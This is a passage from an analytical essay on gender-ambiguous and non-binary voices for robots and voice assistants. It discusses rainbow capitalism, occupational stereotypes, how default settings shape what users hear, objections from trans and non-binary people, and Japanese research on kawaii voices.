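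Another worry is that companies will use a non-binary identity to sell things. Axelsson discusses this as "rainbow capitalism", in which a company profits from queer identity without seriously trying to include queer people. Writers and designers could similarly use a queer robot to appear inclusive without engaging with queer people's lives. The robot might also be wearing queerness "as a mask and a costume", a form of appropriation.

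Axelsson replies that robots already express gender norms, often sexist ones, so leaving them as they are also does harm. That is true, but designers could remove the sexist features without giving the robot any identity, so the harm alone doesn't justify a queer robot. The stronger argument for an openly queer agent is that some queer people want one, and Stolp-Smith and Williams found support for agender robots among trans and non-binary people.

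How a company makes the agent also matters. A company can better answer the charge of rainbow capitalism if it pays non-binary contributors, lets them veto the result and protects users' data than if it just adds a voice for Pride month.

### Stereotypes about jobs

An ambiguous agent may not change people's beliefs about gender and work. Fridin and Belokopytov, cited by De Cet and colleagues, gave a kindergarten robot a feminine voice because most kindergarten staff are women. A robot with an ambiguous voice would not repeat this pattern, but teachers and children would still see that most of the staff are women. People may also infer the robot's gender from its job, as they seem to have done with Quori.

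Designers could instead contradict the stereotype, with a masculine kindergarten robot or a feminine security guard. This makes a clearer point than ambiguity, but some people may be less willing to accept the robot. In a 2014 study of 198 people in Singapore, cited by Reina and colleagues, participants were more comfortable with a masculine-looking robot for security and a feminine-looking one for cleaning.

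Familiarity with the work may do more than either design to reduce stereotyping. Reina and colleagues also cite Nomura and Suzuki, who found that people with stronger gender stereotypes were more likely to link female-looking robots with caring and customer service. Nurses, counsellors and others who worked in such roles relied less on these expectations. The objection is therefore right that ambiguity can't fix stereotypes about jobs, and De Cet, Hope and Torre accept this. Ambiguity may still be useful to a designer who only wants to avoid adding to those stereotypes.

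### Does choice bring back the usual defaults?

In *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser (2020) studied what the public wanted from assistants' voices and personalities. They found no clear consensus and suggested letting people configure their own assistants. This seems fair to everyone, but they asked people what they wanted and did not observe what they would pick.

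Much depends on what happens to people who never open the menu. Suppose that a share *s* of users pick a voice themselves, that a share *c* of those pick an ambiguous one, and that the device gives an ambiguous voice to a share *d* of everyone else. The share of all users who hear an ambiguous voice is then:

share = s × c + (1 − s) × d

In an invented example, 20% of users pick a voice, and 10% of those want an ambiguous one. If the other 80% get a female voice by default, only 2% of all users hear an ambiguous voice. If the device instead assigns them one of five voices at random, one of which is ambiguous, the figure rises to 18%. If everyone has to pick at set-up, it is 10%.

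Adding an ambiguous voice as an option does little to change what most people hear, so a company that wants to weaken stereotypes also has to change the default. Assigning voices at random would do that, but some people will get a voice they dislike. They may also like their device slightly less, judging by the lower product ratings in *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*.

These percentages hardly matter for representation. A non-binary person who wants a particular voice needs it to exist and be easy to find, even if 98% of users never hear it. The objection that choice restores the defaults is therefore strong when the aim is to counter stereotypes, but weak when it is to include people.

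### Rejecting the aim

Some trans and non-binary people think gender-neutral voices are the wrong priority. According to VentureBeat, the people Rincón and colleagues interviewed worried that designers had only "a surface-level approach to trans needs", and the researchers saw this approach in the industry's focus on neutral voices. *Speaking from Experience* also raises privacy concerns, and a company that spends its budget on a new voice while its devices still record everything leaves that harder problem unsolved.

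Some people are content with gendered voices. Before her doctoral research, De Cet asked Swedish and Italian participants to match robots with voices. Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because they reinforce stereotypes, and some asked for a gender-neutral voice. Italian participants described female voices as kinder and more pleasant for helping roles. They may have liked a kind voice without believing that women should serve them. A designer who removes the voice they like should at least admit that this is a loss to them.

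A machine may not be able to have a gender identity at all. Seaborn and colleagues, who favour more inclusive design, argue that people come to have a gender partly through a process in which they and others shape each other, and that agents cannot yet take part in it. If so, an agent can represent a non-binary person, as an actor or a puppet can, without being one. Designers could still create non-binary characters, but the argument counts against marketing an assistant as though the software itself were non-binary.

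People who believe there are only two genders have another reason to object to an openly non-binary assistant, because its label implies that they are wrong. An ambiguous voice with no label doesn't imply this, so they can use it or replace it without giving up their view. This is an argument for offering an ambiguous voice on an assistant that comes with every phone, and keeping openly non-binary identities for characters and products that people choose.

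### Beyond English and the West

De Cet, Hope and Torre limit their advice to Western languages and cultures. Twelve of their 18 participants were white, and all spoke American English. The difference between Swedish and Italian participants suggests that even "Western" is too broad a category.

The categories "man", "woman" and "non-binary" may not fit every culture. Seaborn and colleagues give the example of Two-Spirit people in Indigenous communities in North America. Two-Spirit identity combines gender, sex, sexual orientation and culture, so it doesn't fit well into any of the three. Adding a fourth category wouldn't help much if the designers know nothing about the community.

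*Can Voice Assistants Sound Cute?* (Seaborn, Nam and colleagues, 2023) tested younger- and older-sounding Japanese computer voices and found that those listeners heard as *kawaii* (cute) also tended to sound "gender ambiguous and girlish". So an ambiguous voice can belong to a style that people in Japan know and enjoy, but in the American and British research such voices often struck people as odd. If unfamiliarity causes the unease that some English speakers feel, listeners who grew up with ambiguous cartoon and game characters may feel less of it.

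The evidence is weaker for voices with no gender. *Super Kawaii Vocalics* (Mandai, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) says that the follow-up study of 18 game characters also found "genderless" voices among the cutest, and gives Pikachu from Pokémon as the main example. But the "neither" voices had the lowest average cuteness score in Seaborn and colleagues' game study, which doesn't fit this well, so Pikachu may be an exception.

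Mandai and colleagues then tried to make voices cuter by raising their pitch and formants, in studies with 512 people in total. They expected the higher voices to sound younger and less clearly male or female. Some settings increased cuteness, but only for certain voices and only up to a point. Some voices may already have been as cute as they could get.

The *kawaii* route to ambiguity is a high, childlike voice, whereas Western designers usually aim for a pitch between a typical man's and a typical woman's. The British listeners in De Cet's pilot found the high-pitched Mini less ambiguous than lower voices such as Sam, so a high voice that sounds ambiguous to Japanese listeners may simply sound female to British ones.

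A *kawaii* assistant could also bring back the problem UNESCO complained about. Seaborn, Nam and colleagues include vulnerability in their description of *kawaii*, and the style is seen as girlish. A sweet, childlike assistant that never refuses an order is little better than an obliging female one, even if nobody can tell its gender. A voice that charms people in a game may also cause trouble for an adult who has to use it as their own, as the device user with a child's voice found.

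These studies don't show what non-binary people in Japan want. In Mandai and colleagues' first group of 50 listeners, 39 were men, 11 were women and nobody gave another gender. A company planning a non-binary voice for Japan would have to ask non-binary Japanese speakers what they want, and could start by asking whether they want to sound cute.
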